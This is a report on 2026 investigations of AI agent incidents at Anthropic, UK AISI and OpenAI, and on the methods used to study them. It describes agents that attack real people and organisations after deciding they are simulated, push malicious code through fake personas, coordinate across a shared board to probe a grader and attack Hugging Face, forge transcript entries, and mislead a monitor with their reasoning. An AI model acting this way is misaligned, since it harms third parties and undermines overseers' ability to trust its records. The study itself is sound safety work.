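| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first test, for which the researchers report 150 runs. The models rank differently in the second test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to leave the restricted environment, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

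The AI auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible in this way, so the 82% doesn't estimate what Mythos 5 would do in real use. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly treated something in its environment as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided the people or organisations it encountered were bots or actors.

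Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and took severe actions less often even when they reached that conclusion. But the improvement wasn't uniform. Opus 5 never took the next harmful step when the researchers put it at the decision point in Mythos 5's recorded run, but it almost always did at the corresponding point in the research model's run.

### Why earlier tests gave no warning

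Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some tasks designed to teach the model to stop at legitimate obstacles and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake.

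Even a test of the specific fault might not have singled out Mythos 5. After the incident, the researchers wrote 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and scored each model's bias from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while several older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. A score for one fault doesn't show how much damage the fault will cause. Mythos 5's incident may have been worse because the model was more capable or more persistent, or because the test measures the wrong thing.

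### The incident at UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, after deliberately giving agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake personas to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

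Nine of the 43 runs (21%) went wrong, but those nine weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so some of the nine runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did. The exercise was meant to test agents separately, but it had unintentionally become a multi-agent environment. An error in the task instructions also made some tasks look unsolvable, though agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

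In August, AISI said the evidence on what the agents believed was mixed. For their October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran models in simulated copies of the exercise and asked them about its limits. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

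This result and Anthropic's resampling can both be right, although they appear to conflict. In the resampling, a plain statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. A direct question makes a model consider who might be harmed, but there may be nothing to prompt this during an attack. Asking a model whether an action would be harmful is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

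The two organisations also draw different lessons from simulations. Anthropic is cautious about interpreting harmful actions in its rebuilt scenarios, because a model that says its environment isn't real is correct there. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. These incidents better support their advice, since Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while acting on the real internet. But we still can't assume that harmful actions are as frequent in real use as in a simulation.

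AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic analysed the incident independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine runs in depth and the other eight separately. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents. At AISI, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. Anyone who generalised from Anthropic's incidents alone would have underestimated what the same model could do.

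Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they differ on why newer models behaved better. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. Repeating the simulated exercise while steering the newer models to act as if deployed, with random steering as a control, would help distinguish these explanations.

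### A message board used by 1,200 agents

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

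*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research learned from a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices. They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning.

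The agents' messages and reasoning showed that they wanted to learn how a grader worked. The group had already worked out how to generate correct answers, but the agents believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. An observer who saw only the break-in might have assumed that they wanted the answers to their tasks. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's system didn't include the check they feared, so a false belief that spread through the group helped cause the attack.

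Some of the behaviour could only have appeared in a group. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents that were running out of time volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Agents that hesitated sometimes came under pressure to run the experiments anyway.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it could email a real researcher to gain access to data, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did.

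The records can't separate the board's influence from the agents' existing readiness to cheat. Measuring that influence would require rerunning some of these agents without the board's messages.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't do that for the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't ask it follow-up questions or resample its decisions, and they don't describe any analysis of activations. Investigators can still read transcripts after losing access to a model, but the other methods need a working copy. Keeping one for investigators, under tight security, would let them use more of these methods after the next incident.

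Anthropic rebuilt a simplified version of this attack, in which a single agent could find notes left by others. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat did in 38% of runs. The result suggests that learning to cheat in training can make such attacks more likely, but the simulation didn't test how hundreds of copies of an ordinary model would behave if they could reply to one another.

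### When the record is unreliable

Behavioural observation also depends on an accurate record. The agents at OpenAI learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) contain such false entries. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to notice.

The investigators also couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. These AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious code submission that had a misleading label, but didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts were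 lying, but doubted they would have noticed.

The investigators' understanding changed over three visits. By the second, they had about 285 transcripts, covering only around 30% of the activity. They were still unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, and they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project. After OpenAI provided a nearly complete set, they learned that it was an agent's name and found the false entries that an earlier search for deception had missed. A report published after the first visit would have left out some of the most important behaviour.

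### Where the methods agreed and clashed

The methods agreed most closely on Opus 4.7. Its written reasoning, its answers and the resampling all indicated that it knew the company was real but assumed it had permission. For Mythos 5, the judgements of the separate copies, the shifting answers and the activations all suggested that its confidence that it was in a simulation wasn't justified. These results are less independent than they look, because they all use material from the same run, and language models graded much of it.

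Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and activation analysis, whose results depend on how researchers carry them out. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the investigation, in which taking written reasoning at face value led to an explanation that Anthropic later withdrew, and resampling gave the clearest evidence about what made each model stop. Anthropic also says it has the most confidence in results that compare conditions, as resampling does.

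The clearest conflict appeared when Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the recorded runs. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped with the research model, whose incident the monitor caught only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged nothing in the actions themselves. A developer could run the monitor both ways and investigate whenever either version flags something.

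### The effect of hindsight

Investigators chose these runs because they ended badly, so they already knew the outcome when they looked for its causes. A long run contains many remarks that look ominous in hindsight. In 1,881 actions, for example, the researchers found five statements in which Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It made none of them while considering a harmful action. Similar remarks may be common in harmless runs that nobody examined.

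The same problem affects the activation results. Suppose descriptions of a real environment also appeared in 15% of comparable actions in simulated runs (an invented figure). The 19% in Mythos 5's run would then be only about 1.3 times the usual rate, which is little evidence of hidden doubt. If the usual rate were 2%, the run's rate would be more than nine times as high, which would be much stronger evidence.

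To look for other incidents, Anthropic used software to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes it less likely that Anthropic missed many others, but four in 481 million isn't a useful incident rate, because few of the transcripts came from runs that combined an open internet connection with an impossible hacking task.

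A related risk is that designers rebuilding an incident can adjust the scenario until the known behaviour appears. Anthropic now uses its new scenarios in testing before release, which should help catch a repeat of the incident. Future developers may also train their models on similar situations, so good results would show less about how the models behave in unfamiliar ones.

A company's interest in how its own incidents look may bias its account of them, and outside investigators can correct some of that bias. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred. With these, its researchers could first define a warning sign, such as a particular change in reasoning or activations, and then count how often it appears in ordinary runs. If it is rare there, they could look for it in later incidents that were not used to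 choose it.
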